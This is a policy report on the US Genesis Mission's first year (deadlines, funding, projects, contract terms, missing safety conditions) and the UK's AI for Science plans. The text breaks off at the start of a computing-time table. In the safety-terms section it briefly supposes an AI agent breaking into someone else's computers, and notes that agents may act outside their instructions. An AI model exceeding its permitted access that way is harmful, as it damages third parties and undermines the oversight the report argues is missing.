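The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* describes the priorities behind the challenges as "stress tests" for the platform. This approach is sensible because engineers quickly find out what a platform lacks when they use it on real problems. But each challenge also needs a clear criterion for success. The grid challenge has one, while the plan to make particle accelerators "adaptive and autonomous" could count as a success at almost any point. IFP, a think tank that favors faster technological progress, wants the mission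 to succeed. Its *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* makes what seems a fair criticism, recommending challenges with quantifiable outcomes and more selectivity about which parts of the platform to develop. It also urges Congress to demand clear goals and then support the program.

### Which deadlines the department met

The order's deadlines run from November 24, 2025. Most require Wright to identify, review or submit something inside the government, so the public record is incomplete.

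| Due date | Task | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 (60 days) | Submit at least 20 challenges to Kratsios | 26 challenges public on February 12; date of submission unclear |
| 30 days after submission | Kratsios reviews the list and coordinates an expanded one with other agencies | Expanded list public on July 22 |
| February 22 (90 days) | Identify available computing, storage and networks | Main facilities appear in the March slides; no full inventory is public |
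| March 24 (120 days) | Identify first data and models; plan how to add outside datasets securely | Security and vetting plan still in progress on March 27 |
| July 22 (240 days) | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities | No review is public |
| August 21 (270 days) | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge | Video demonstration on July 22 |
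| November 24 (one year) | Send the first annual report to the president | Public fact sheet that day; no report is public |

The challenge list may well have been on time, because the January deadline was for sending it to Kratsios, not for publishing it. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reported on February 12 that the department would publish the list soon. The expanded list looks late. If Kratsios received the first list on schedule, his 30-day deadline for the expanded list passed in February, five months before it was made public.

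The security plan was probably late too. In February, FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026) reported that Gil was confident about the coming deadlines. Yet the department's slides from March 27, three days after the due date, show a group of experts still "devising" a plan for cybersecurity and user vetting, though that plan may be broader than the one the order required. Either way, the department started scientific projects before it settled who could use the platform and how to protect it.

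The first version of the platform appeared a month early, at a summit in Washington. After several delays, the audience watched a recorded video, which disappointed some of them. The video presented the model gateway, simulation agents, laboratory datasets and a single login for all partners. Each laboratory had its own rules about who could access its systems, which made the login harder to set up. Georgia Tourassi of Oak Ridge called it an administrative challenge as well as a technical one.

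The order told Wright only to "seek to demonstrate an initial operating capability", so the video probably met the requirement. But a recorded tour is weak evidence that a scientist can take a question through the whole loop. In November the Department of Energy reported that more than 450 people had attended a hackathon and developed "a strong starting point" for integrating their work into the platform. In early December the department's main page for the mission still said it "is building" the platform. The platform is best described as an early version that some research teams can use, with much of the integration still to come.

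The annual report is the hardest item to assess because the order doesn't require Wright to publish it, only to send it to the president through Kratsios and the White House budget office. He may have delivered it on time. The public got the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026), which leads mostly with inputs: the number of projects, the institutions involved and a new supercomputer called Lux. It describes two large projects, on nuclear power and the electricity grid, by what they "will" do, which is reasonable after one year but doesn't yet show that science is moving faster.

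### Security clauses and missing safety conditions

The order sets nearly all of its conditions in two sections. Section 3(b) requires Wright to run the platform in line with classification rules, supply-chain security and federal cybersecurity standards. Section 5(c) requires him to write "uniform and stringent" rules for outside partners' access to data, models and computers, including compliance with privacy and export-control law. He must also set up procedures to vet users to "the highest standards".

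These are all security controls, and they are worth having on a platform that will hold nuclear research and companies' private data. The department seems to take them seriously. Gil said in February that his teams simulate AI-driven cyberattacks on their own systems and use what they learn to improve their defenses. An outside partner who fails the vetting presumably gets no access. The order lets Wright decide what partners must show, and it provides for no independent check on the department.

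The order's conditions cover spying, theft and hacking. They don't address what an approved user might do with the AI, or what the AI might do on its own. The word "safety" does not appear in the order. It does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities before adding it to the platform, to keep an agent within set limits, or to have a person approve an experiment before a robot runs it. It has no biosecurity clause, although it requires the program to cover biotechnology. Its only rule on research integrity is an instruction to track where data came from.

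A project at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory shows why this could matter. Its scientists want to design proteins that bind particular metals, which would help recover critical minerals. They plan to use AI to propose designs, test them in the laboratory and feed the results into the next round. Their purpose is harmless, but much the same loop could help someone design a toxin, and vetting examines the person more than the request. Vetting also would not prevent an honest scientist's agent from making a dangerous mistake.

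Wright could add such protections in the 240-day review of robotic laboratories, which has to cover the "technical and operational standards needed" for AI-directed experiments. He could interpret these standards to include limits on what an agent may direct a robot to make, though the order doesn't require him to.

Defenders of the order could reply that other rules also apply. Agencies must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", so existing laboratory safety rules remain in force, and the DNA screening policy will cover university teams with federal life sciences funding. A short order that sets up a program is perhaps the wrong place for technical tests, and the Department of Energy can add its own. The department has a model evaluation team and a safety and security team, and its *Models Team Fact Sheet* promises "high-assurance agents".

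This argument has some merit, but the DNA policy sets no requirements for AI models, and a team's title reveals little about which dangers it looks for or whether it can stop a release. The department's March call for research proposals offers a small clue about its priorities. Four topics covered the platform's general needs, including cybersecurity for AI-driven workflows, but none of the four was specifically about controlling agents or testing models for dangerous abilities.

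The gap matters more because the Department of Energy has announced a set of open-weight foundation models for science, developed with companies. Once people can download a model, the department can no longer control who uses it by vetting platform users. Any screening for dangerous abilities therefore has to happen before release, and the order does not require it.

The annual report does not have to cover safety either. It must cover the platform's status, integration between laboratories, users and training, research results, partnerships, and any need for new authority or support. Wright could raise a safety problem under the last of these, but he has no duty to report accidents, misuse, failed tests or agents that act outside their instructions, so the president might not learn of them from the report.

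At the December 2025 hearing, members of Congress asked Gil about agents without clear limits and about adversaries who might reverse-engineer the mission's models. He promised to do "a tremendous amount to protect what we're creating", which addresses reverse-engineering more directly than it addresses the limits on agents. He also said the only way he could see the mission failing was "that we don't move fast enough". This race mentality can work against safety requirements.

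Sokhansanj and Arnold were more hopeful. They noted that the order does not refer to any specific safety regulations, new or existing, and called for updated oversight of dual-use research, but they also saw the mission as a chance to build expertise inside government. They expected the platform to begin with federal researchers and a small group of partners, and warned that access would become much harder to manage as the platform grew. By July 2026 the department had already promised access to 278 teams from 342 institutions.

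Federal rules clearly cover research that the government funds, but they may not cover a private scientist who takes a federal model or dataset and does the laboratory work independently. Under Section 5(c), Wright must draw up standard agreements for sharing data and models. He could use these contracts to require a biosecurity review or a report of any accident, even from a company that takes no federal money.

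## The Genesis Mission's first year: money, projects and partners

President Trump's order gave the Genesis Mission no money of its own. The Department of Energy has paid for the first year mostly from its regular budget, with some extra money from Congress. Companies have also made large contributions of computing time or model access instead of cash. Officials have announced sums from $30 million to more than $5 billion, and press accounts often mix them up.

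### What the announced sums refer to

| Amount | Who provides it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than $5 billion | More than 15 federal agencies | Research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities |
| About $2.5 billion | Companies | Computing time, access to AI models, tokens and other support |
| $1 billion | United States and Japan | Joint research, starting with AI-run laboratories |
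| $320 million | Department of Energy | Awards to build the platform |
| $293.76 million | Department of Energy | The main call for research projects |
| $159 million | Department of Energy | Twelve larger projects, announced in October 2026 |

Some of these sums probably overlap, so adding them up would be a mistake.

The largest figure, more than $5 billion, comes from a July 22 White House press release, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Many of the contributions it lists are things the agencies already had. The Department of Veterans Affairs is bringing health records and the genetic data of its Million Veteran Program, and NASA has more than 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft. The release doesn't break down the total by agency, describe it as new money, or indicate whether officials assigned a dollar value to datasets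 and facilities.

*White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) wrongly described the $5 billion as funding 278 projects that the Energy Department announced the same day. Those projects came from the department's own call for applications, which had a budget of $293.76 million. Dividing $5 billion among them would give each about $18 million on average, whereas the department's smaller awards are worth $750,000 at most.

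Wilkinson reports that the companies' $2.5 billion consists of computing, model access, tokens "and more". Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies charge by the token. The value of these contributions depends heavily on how the companies price them, since a company that counts tokens at its list price could report several times what they actually cost it to provide.

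The Japanese partnership, which the department announced in June, is the mission's first with another country. According to the Potomac Officers Club, teams from both countries' research institutions will begin with laboratory systems that combine AI and robotics.

### How much of the money is new

Most of the Energy Department's spending on Genesis is existing money under a new name. IFP traced the $320 million for the platform and the $294 million for research projects mainly to the department's regular annual appropriations, including the Office of Science's roughly $8 billion a year, and to a fund that the national laboratories use for research of their own choosing.

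Congress did provide some money specifically for AI. The 2025 budget law gave the department the $150 million for scientific AI models that Sokhansanj and Arnold pointed to, plus $115 million for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Even if the department spent all $265 million on the platform and the research projects, about $349 million of the $614 million would still have to come from elsewhere in its budget.

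Existing money can pay for new work, but IFP also found that the department drew its challenges largely from projects already under way at the laboratories. The nuclear energy challenge, for example, builds on computer models of reactors at Idaho National Laboratory. The announced totals therefore overstate how much research exists only because of Genesis.

### How the department chose projects

The Department of Energy opened its call on March 17, 2026. Small teams could apply for Phase I awards of $500,000 to $750,000, which last nine months and are meant to show that an idea works. Large teams could apply directly for Phase II. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) put those awards at $6 million to $15 million over three years. The department's official page for the call, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), lists deadlines of May 1 for Phase I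 and May 19 for Phase II. Teams that won a Phase I award have until December 17 to apply for Phase II.

Every application had to come from more than one institution. Under the rules reproduced in Grantable's *The Genesis Mission*, companies had to cover at least 20% of their own research costs and half the cost of any demonstration or commercial work. National laboratories had no such requirement. An institution could lead only one application in each subject area, and a scientist could be lead investigator on only one.

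Reviewers included AI specialists and experts in the relevant science. An AI-generated summary of the department's March webinar, posted by MIT (2026), lists the criteria as scientific innovation, the potential for "AI advantage", relevance to the department's mission, and the strength of the team and its plan. It does not list the safety of the resulting model as a criterion.

According to Stan, the Department of Energy received more than 5,000 applications, so fewer than 6% succeeded. Its announcement, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), calls this the largest response to a funding opportunity in the department's history. Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4. Companies are nonetheless the largest group of participants, with 157 of the 342 institutions.

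The subtitle of the same press release rounds 278 up to "nearly 300 projects". The figure of 297 dates from October, when the department added 12 Phase II and six Phase I projects. Those additions bring the total to only 296, and the department hasn't explained the extra one. All these figures count selections. The number of signed agreements may be lower, because the department warned in July that a selection did not commit it to pay and that it could cancel negotiations for any reason.

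The awards also appear to total more than the $293.76 million in the call. The largest July project, on nuclear energy, is worth $60 million over three years. If the other 277 each received the smallest possible award, they would cost about $139 million. The October awards would bring the total to roughly $360 million. The most likely explanation is that the three-year awards include money for later years, which Congress has yet to provide. Contributions from the partners might account for some of the difference.

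### Three funded projects

**Energy.** Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, is building a device called SPARC to show that fusion can produce more energy than it takes to heat the fuel. The company leads a Phase II project to build a computer model of SPARC, called a "digital twin", that engineers keep correcting with measurements from the real device.

Operators of such a device choose the magnet currents, heating and fuel for each pulse. With a twin, they can try the settings in software first and discard those likely to make the hot fuel escape and damage the walls. After a real pulse, they compare the sensor readings with the prediction and adjust the model. Detailed simulations of fusion fuel can be too slow to run between pulses, but an AI model trained on their results can often approximate them well and much faster.

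This project will be fairly easy to judge, because the twin's predictions can be checked against the next pulse. It also gives public support to one company's product, which makes the cost-sharing rule important.

**Basic science.** MIT leads a project on quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks into protons and neutrons. Physicists know the equations but can't solve most of them on paper. Instead, they replace space and time with a grid of points, use a supercomputer to generate many random configurations of the force field on the grid, and average a quantity such as a particle's mass over all of them. Finer grids give more accurate answers, but the computing time needed to generate independent configurations rises steeply.

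The department's announcement doesn't specify how the MIT team will use AI. In one established method, a trained model proposes configurations, and a mathematical rule accepts or rejects each one in a way that corrects for the model's errors. Few scientific uses of AI have such a dependable built-in check, which means that a bad model wastes computing time but doesn't bias the final answer.

**National security.** Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, leads a project called AXESS to design microchips for space, high radiation and extreme cold. Chip design software is normally calibrated for ordinary temperatures, but transistors behave differently near absolute zero. Radiation can also corrupt a chip's memory or wear the chip out. According to its full title, the project aims to speed up the path from "specs to silicon", or from a list of requirements to a working chip. AI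 could propose circuits, test them in simulation and revise them before anyone pays to manufacture one.

The same chips could serve particle detectors, quantum computers, satellites or weapons. The department doesn't name a military customer, but the White House lists national security among the purposes of its microelectronics challenge. The NNSA and the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, jointly plan to use AI agents to shorten the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapon parts.

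### The October awards for "Super Intelligence"

All three projects are among the 12 that the Department of Energy announced on October 8 in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The project descriptions are of specialized scientific tools, despite the reference to "super intelligence" in the title.

The 12 projects share $159 million, or about $13 million each. Besides the three above, they include:

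- a fivefold expansion of the database of known RNA structures, led by the University of California San Diego, to train models that could help engineer crops and microbes
- tools for designing enzymes, at the University of Washington
- a search for molecules that separate rare-earth elements from domestic sources, at the University of Illinois
- a system of several AI agents that maps and manages underground geothermal reservoirs, at the University of California Irvine
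- a shared platform for designing particle accelerators and running them autonomously, at Lawrence Berkeley

The RNA project may have the most lasting value, because RNA research has nothing comparable to the Protein Data Bank. The RNA collection would still be much smaller than that after a fivefold increase, but the work is slow and expensive, and companies have little reason to do it and share the results. The money also seems to suit Genesis's scientific aims better than the race for frontier AI that officials often talk about.

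In the same week, the Department of Energy announced $30 million over three years for four robotics testbeds at national laboratories, and $96 million for 67 early-career scientists (*The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science*, 2026). The $96 million belongs to a separate Office of Science program, although news reports such as Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026) listed it alongside the Genesis awards.

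### What companies give and get

In December 2025 the department signed memorandums of understanding with 24 organizations. Such memorandums usually record what both sides intend to do without obliging either to do it. The list in insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025) includes the frontier AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, chipmakers such as NVIDIA and AMD, and smaller firms such as Periodic Labs, which builds autonomous laboratories. Some of the organizations already had projects with the national laboratories, while others had only expressed interest.

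The department also set up a Genesis Mission Consortium, which grew from about 40 members in July to around 70 in November. According to IFP, members are expected to contribute computing power, tokens, expertise or other in-kind support. In return they benefit from the department's data, expertise and infrastructure. Researchers don't have to join to apply for funding, and winning an award doesn't make them members.

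Actual work with companies takes place under several types of contract. ExecutiveGov describes three:

- an intermediary organization that helps small firms work with the government
- a consortium with flexible funding agreements
- the laboratories' traditional contracts, under which they do research jointly with a company or for it

Both sides plausibly gain from this exchange. Scientists get models their laboratories could not build, and the companies get demanding users and a closer relationship with a large customer. But the data could be worth more to an AI developer than the tokens cost it to provide. IFP recommends arranging partnerships so that federal scientists learn from industry and use its resources, "rather than simply giving funds, data, or scientific expertise to industry". IFP's description of membership leaves open whether a company may train its next model on federal data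 or on the questions scientists ask the current one. It also includes no safety test that a company's model must pass before scientists use it.

### Who owns the results

The terms for the funded projects are clearer because the department published sample contracts. These are "other transaction" agreements, which are flexible contracts outside the usual rules for grants and government purchasing. Inside Government Contracts' *DOE Announces a New Funding Opportunity Under the Genesis Mission* (2026) explains that the department can either pay a fixed price for each completed milestone or reimburse costs as they arise.

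The milestone version of the Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) divides the work into four steps. The partners sign an agreement among themselves, prepare their data, build an AI model with it and submit their final reports. The department pays for each step only after it accepts the result.

Ownership depends on what the team produces:

- **Inventions.** The parties choose between the standard federal patent clause and a simplified one. Under the standard clause, recipients can usually keep an invention while the government gets a license to use it. Products based on the invention must be made substantially in the United States unless the department grants a waiver.
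- **Data.** Recipients can mark most of the data they deliver as protected. They can't do this with summaries, general performance results or data that they have already published.
- **Models.** The partners decide among themselves who holds the rights, but they must make the finished model available to other scientists through the American Science Cloud, the platform's shared computing system.

The sample contracts also require a team to say which software, data and models it will release under an open-source license and to justify any exceptions. Wagner (2026), in *Department of Energy Selects 278 Genesis Mission Projects*, warned companies that the department can claim broad rights to use new intellectual property and advised them to weigh the costs before signing.

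National laboratories receive the money under their existing contracts with the department rather than by signing these agreements. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026) has an added clause on data rights for Genesis work.

### Safety terms in the call and the contracts

Wright could use the standard agreements to add the safety conditions that the order lacks, but the sample contracts suggest that he mostly used them to add security requirements.

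Organizations that China, Russia, North Korea, Iran or Belarus own or control can't take part, and other foreign organizations need a waiver. Leading scientists must disclose their foreign ties and other funding, and the department keeps checking for foreign influence throughout the project. If it finds a serious risk that the team can't reduce, it can withhold payment, take back money or end the agreement. The recipient can't appeal the outcome of the department's review.

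The workplace safety protections are ordinary but enforceable. Teams at a federal site must follow its safety rules, and the laboratory can order them to stop work if they don't. Recipients must also report deaths, injuries that require hospital treatment, serious failures of hazard controls and "any other incident that has the potential for high visibility in the media". If an AI agent broke into someone else's computers, recipients would probably have to report it under that last item, but only because it could attract media coverage.

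The third milestone, where the team delivers its model, includes a passage that comes closest to setting a requirement on the AI model itself. The model must "demonstrate capabilities for interpretability, control, and robustness against adversarial attacks" and have a secure design that reduces the risk of misuse. Interpretability, control and robustness are also the three subjects that the AI Action Plan chose for its safety research program. If the passage stays in a signed milestone contract, the department can refuse to pay for a model that fails to meet it. The order itself does not tie funding to how a model behaves.

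However, the passage is in brackets, which mark text for the negotiators to fill in, change or drop, so the sample can't show how many teams have to meet the requirement. The passage also sets no test or pass mark and leaves the judgment to the department's own staff. A team could run a few easy attacks on its model and report that the model held up.

The sample contract's articles do not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, and they contain no biosecurity clause. This omission is notable because the program funds enzyme design, and odd because the contract's stated purpose includes "the development and deployment of self-improving AI models". A model that keeps changing can become more dangerous after the department accepts it, so even a required check at delivery would not be enough.

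The call's sections on funding and eligibility set no conditions on the safety of AI models. The call also includes about 20 pages of general federal policy requirements, where any biosecurity rules for all of the department's research would normally appear. The contracts require recipients to follow relevant laws and executive orders. The DNA screening policy should also apply to some of the three-year projects before they end, but it sets no rules for AI models.

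Most of these projects are unlikely to produce anything dangerous. A capability test for a model of geothermal reservoirs, for example, would be a waste of time. Contracts could sensibly reserve such tests for biology, chemistry and agents that control equipment. The department could do this because it negotiates the milestones separately for each project. It revised the samples on July 20, according to the Department of Energy's official grants listing, *The Genesis Mission*, and it plans another round of applications during the 2027 fiscal year.

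### The money in Congress

Gil told Wilkinson in November that "we are limited by funding". He described Genesis as a decade-long effort that can't reach its intended scale unless Congress adopts it as its own. So far Congress has been friendly to the program but careful with money.

Trump's budget request for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, included $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum in the Energy Department, but nothing under the Genesis Mission's own name. According to IFP, the office would support Genesis and build new AI supercomputers. Gil had been pressing for the supercomputers for months, arguing that the government had too little AI computing of its own.

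Both chambers rejected the request. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft that would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three of the department's offices. This is less than 40% of the request, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the Senate draft caps Genesis spending without guaranteeing that the offices' budgets will grow by that amount.

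Congress had not passed a final budget by late November. The department and its laboratories were running on a stopgap law that holds funding at 2026 levels and expires at midnight on December 11. Congress can pass a final budget, extend the stopgap or let funding lapse. An extension would keep existing work going, but stopgap laws usually don't allow agencies to start new programs. Phase I teams must apply for larger awards within six days after the stopgap expires, so they may have to write their proposals without knowing how much money there will be.

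### Whether Genesis takes money from other research

If most of the money comes from existing budgets, Genesis may be taking funds from other research. *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research*, a blog post by Granted AI, a company that sells software to grant applicants, makes this complaint most bluntly. It argues that Genesis has no new appropriations and displaces ordinary Office of Science grants. Another Granted AI post claims that nuclear physics is losing funding first.

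A company whose customers are worried grant applicants is a weak source for this, and its claim about appropriations goes too far, since the 2025 law did provide $265 million. But when a budget stays flat, money for a new program has to come from existing ones.

In an interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. The department's program design gives him a possible defense. If a laboratory wins a Genesis award for work it was already planning, the money still funds the same field. For example, an award for using AI to analyze nuclear physics detector data still supports nuclear physics.

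But the more Genesis pays for work that would have happened anyway, the weaker the case that it has sped up science. Any money it spends on really new work, beyond what Congress added, must have been taken from something else. Spending figures for each Office of Science program, before and after the awards, would show whether Genesis has mostly paid for work that would have happened anyway or moved money from other work to new work.

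The administration's wider budget plans help explain the suspicion. At a House hearing, Representative Deborah Ross, a Democrat from North Carolina, welcomed the mission but warned that cuts would weaken it. McKenzie reported that she cited a proposed 7% cut to the Office of Science for 2026, billions of dollars in terminated grants and the firing of "world-class scientists". Trump proposed cutting the National Science Foundation (NSF) from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion for 2027. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, told Liu that the $300 million call was good but that he worried about it coming alongside a 55% cut to NSF.

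That proposed cut is about 16 times the size of the Genesis call. Congress doesn't have to accept it, and *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that Senate appropriators, unlike the House, want modest increases for NSF and for science at NASA. Some of the trouble researchers describe also has other causes. A researcher at the University of North Carolina told Liu that his computer science department had limited its intake of graduate researchers for lack of money, but the limits began in 2024, before Genesis existed.

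## The UK AI Opportunities Action Plan and AI for Science Strategy

The UK's program began with an outside adviser's report, whereas the Genesis Mission began with a presidential order. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) at the request of Peter Kyle, who then ran the department. Its 50 recommendations cover the whole economy, and science is a fairly small part of them. Ten months later the government published the AI for Science Strategy, which directs up to £137 million to research and sets a goal of developing drugs ready for human trials within 100 days.

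### The Action Plan's argument for public investment

Clifford thinks AI could be the government's "single biggest lever" for achieving its main goals, especially the fastest sustained growth in the G7. He singles out AI for science and robotics as emerging British strengths that could help the rest of the economy.

He admits that nobody knows what AI will look like in ten years, so he describes public investment as an "asymmetric bet", in which investing too little is much riskier than investing too much. If AI progress slows, the UK will still benefit from today's models and from the computers and skills it has paid for. If progress continues, a country with no stake in advanced AI may find that others make the important decisions about science and work.

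This premise about falling behind is more careful than the one in Trump's order, because it doesn't require the UK to beat anyone. But the comparison leaves out that faster AI development could itself cause harm. That omission would matter less if the money went only to specialized scientific tools, but Clifford also wants the UK to help build frontier AI, to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker".

### Compute, data and a sovereign AI unit

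The AI Research Resource is a group of public supercomputers that British researchers and start-ups can use for free. Clifford recommended expanding it at least twentyfold by 2030, and the UK government accepted this in its response to the plan. Clifford expected each pound spent on AI chips to buy eight times as much computing by 2030, so hardware with twenty times the capacity would cost about two and a half times as much.

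However, he assumes that AI's computing needs will keep growing fourfold each year, or roughly a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, a twentyfold expansion would leave the public computers further behind the largest private ones. He seems to accept this, since he writes that the UK needs to "run to stand still" and expects public machines to provide only a small fraction of its AI computing. To make the most of them, he recommends appointing directors who can quickly give large amounts of computing time to a few important projects.

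Clifford asked the government to identify at least five valuable public datasets for AI researchers and to pay for new ones. A planned National Data Library would coordinate the work. He also suggested offering computing time and access to proprietary data together to attract researchers and start-ups to the UK. He pointed out that data missing from current models' training sets is especially valuable, and that public scientific data may be a good source of it. He expected such data to contribute to both "frontier AI progress" and useful applications.

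The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* ends with its most ambitious recommendation, a new unit called UK Sovereign AI with a mandate to maximize "the UK's stake in frontier AI". It could invest in companies, find them sites for data centers, give them "responsible access" to the most valuable public datasets and connect them with the security services. In exchange, the unit should secure the UK a share of the economic benefits and some influence over how frontier AI is governed.

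This kind of exchange makes sense when the state has inputs that companies want. Clifford asks for more in return than the published terms of the Genesis consortium require. But a shareholding or a say in decisions isn't a safety condition, and he doesn't recommend that a company pass any test before it receives data or money.

The AI Opportunities Action Plan's safety recommendations are separate from the investment offer. The plan recommends that the government keep funding and expanding the AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models, and explain quickly how it will regulate those models. It also recommends paying for better tools for checking that AI systems work as their makers claim. The plan states that the government must protect people from the most serious risks "without blocking the path towards AI's transformative potential", and recommends that every regulator publish an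 annual account of how it has enabled AI-driven innovation.

### The £2 billion for 2026–2030

The government describes the plan's main funding in two different ways. In the AI for Science Strategy, ministers wrote that they were investing £2 billion between 2026 and 2030 to deliver the Action Plan, including up to £137 million through the strategy. Two months later, in the foreword to the UK government's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), the prime minister wrote that the £2 billion was for expanding computing capacity twentyfold.

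The two descriptions of the £2 billion can't both be exactly right, because the strategy also funds research teams and datasets. Compute is probably the largest part, and the foreword's description is probably simplified. The strategy puts the expansion of the AI Research Resource at £1 billion.

In either case, the £137 million is about 7% of the total, or £34 million a year, and "up to" means the government could spend less. The figure also understates what the UK spends on AI for science, because it excludes much of the public computing and the Sovereign AI Unit, which has up to £500 million. The government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, have separately committed up to £600 million to a Health Data Research Service that will give scientists a single place to request access to large health datasets.

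According to the progress report, the government had met 38 of the 50 commitments by January 2026.

### The AI for Science Strategy's 15 actions

The strategy aims to develop "frontier capability in AI-driven science", which means autonomous laboratories and AI agents for research, and to keep the UK among the world's scientific leaders as other researchers adopt AI. Ministers chose engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technologies as priority fields because Britain is already strong in them and AI could help them progress.

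Three "pillars" (data, compute, and people and culture) support the second objective. The 15 actions are divided as follows:

| Part of the strategy | Actions | Main commitments |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven science | 1–2 | A call for autonomous laboratories, a framework for safe deployment of AI systems that do research, and studies of how AI changes science |
| Data | 3–6 | Better storage of experimental data by 2030, new datasets, three to five trials of ways to collect unpublished results, and storage close to supercomputers |
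| Compute | 7–8 | Computing time for the priority fields and a study of whether universities could share idle computers |
| People and culture | 9–14 | Doctoral training for at least 1,000 researchers over five years, fellowships, larger mixed teams, technical careers and shared tests of AI models |
| Missions | 15 | A "handful" of further missions in 2026 |

Under the data actions, ministers plan to follow the example of the Protein Data Bank by favoring new datasets designed for a particular research problem over cleaning up old ones. The exception is old data from measurements nobody could repeat, such as the UK Atomic Energy Authority's decades of fusion data. The trials in action 5 would collect "dark data" that scientists rarely publish, such as failed experiments and details of laboratory setups. The government will also ask drug and materials companies to share some of their own negative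 results, but it doesn't say what the companies would get in return.

Action 14 also draws on AlphaFold's history by funding communities of scientists to set up blind tests like CASP in more fields. One suggested test would measure how well models predict the tiny defects that form in materials for fusion power plants. Such tests could be cheap and useful, especially since companies have an incentive to publish only flattering results about their own models.

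The government says there is strong evidence that autonomous laboratories will speed up research, but it lists "reproducible evidence that AI can accelerate discovery" among the hardest things still to achieve. Action 2 pays for some of the research needed to find out whether it can. The UK Metascience Unit, which studies how science works, has funded 18 early-career fellows to look at AI's effects on research and will run a national survey of how scientists use it. The survey could show how widely AI is used, but not, by itself, whether scientists discover more as a result.

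The strategy also draws on the Tech Prosperity Deal that the UK and the United States signed in September 2025. The deal's stated objectives include developing scientific datasets in areas that matter to both countries. The UK government cites this as an example of useful collaboration on data, but the strategy gives it no budget and doesn't name a dataset, a partner institution or any rules on who may train models with the results.

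### The 100-day drug mission

The strategy defines a mission as an ambitious target, with a deadline, that scientists could reach only with the help of AI. The first mission is to speed up drug discovery enough to develop "trial-ready drugs within 100 days" by 2030. The government also promises to help deploy new treatments faster, but gives no figure for how much faster.

"Trial-ready" is the important word. Developing a drug takes many steps, and the mission concentrates on those before the first human volunteer receives a dose:

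| Step | What happens | What the mission offers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Scientists identify a protein or process in the body that a drug could act on | AI agents that search papers, genetic data and health records |
| Designing a molecule | Chemists look for a compound that binds to the target | New data and models for predicting binding |
| Improving the molecule | Chemists adjust it so that the body absorbs it without harmful effects | Models that predict toxicity, immune reactions and how the body processes a drug |
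| Preclinical testing | Scientists test the drug in cells and animals | A £30 million research hub that will develop new ways to test drugs, and work with regulators on accepting evidence from AI |
| Clinical trials | Doctors test the drug in people | Help with trial design and with choosing participants, but no time limit |
| Approval, manufacturing and supply | Regulators review the evidence and patients get the drug | No target |

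The mission therefore leaves the slowest and most expensive part of drug development outside the 100 days. Ministers say this is because they see the best opportunities for AI in the preclinical phase, which is reasonable. But most drugs that enter human trials fail, so if laboratories produce candidates faster without choosing them better, more trials could fail. Better models of toxicity would help laboratories choose, and the linked health data might too. The mission's value depends on these models and data at least as much as on speed.

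Ministers also see a use for these tools in a pandemic. They note that a COVID-19 vaccine based on mRNA, a molecule that carries genetic instructions, was available after 63 days because scientists had already developed the technology for other diseases. That example shows why a 100-day target is plausible, but the target omits testing in people, which took most of the rest of 2020 for this vaccine.

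It will also be hard to tell whether the mission has succeeded. The government doesn't say when the 100 days begin, how many drugs must meet the deadline, or who decides that a drug is ready. The starting point matters because a team with a well-understood target and a technology it has used before has a much easier task than one starting with an unfamiliar disease. One drug that took 99 days from a favorable starting point could count as success, even if every other project took as long as before.

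### What OpenBind's £8 million buys

The best-defined part of the mission is OpenBind, a consortium at Diamond Light Source in Oxfordshire. Diamond is a national facility that produces very bright X-rays, which scientists use to work out the positions of atoms. DSIT has invested £8 million in OpenBind to create what the government expects to be the world's largest collection of data on how drugs interact with proteins.

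The data should fill a gap that AlphaFold left. Chemists can't tell from a protein's shape alone which of millions of possible molecules will bind to it, or how tightly. To find out, scientists can grow crystals of the protein, add a molecule and use X-rays to see where it attaches. They measure the strength of the bond separately. A model trained on enough of both kinds of data could predict where and how tightly molecules that nobody has made yet would bind, so chemists would have to make and test fewer. It could also predict whether a drug would bind to the wrong protein and cause side effects.

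Eight million pounds is a small sum for OpenBind's work. Hill and Stein put the cost of solving a single new protein structure at $100,000 or more, so the money would buy only about a hundred structures at that price. OpenBind can do much better because it automates the work and can test many molecules on the same protein instead of starting from nothing each time, but the investment's success still depends on experiments being cheap and fast.

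The seed funding also predated the strategy by five months. The Sovereign AI Unit provided it in June 2025. The government's progress report describes the dataset as a way to support British companies, which fits the unit's economic purpose. A model trained on the dataset would be a specialized scientific tool, so the funding is a good example of public spending that helps science without doing much to advance frontier AI.

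### How much computing time scientists can get

The strategy offers researchers three sizes of computing-time allowance. The last column of this table shows how many AI chips would have to run continuously to use up each one.

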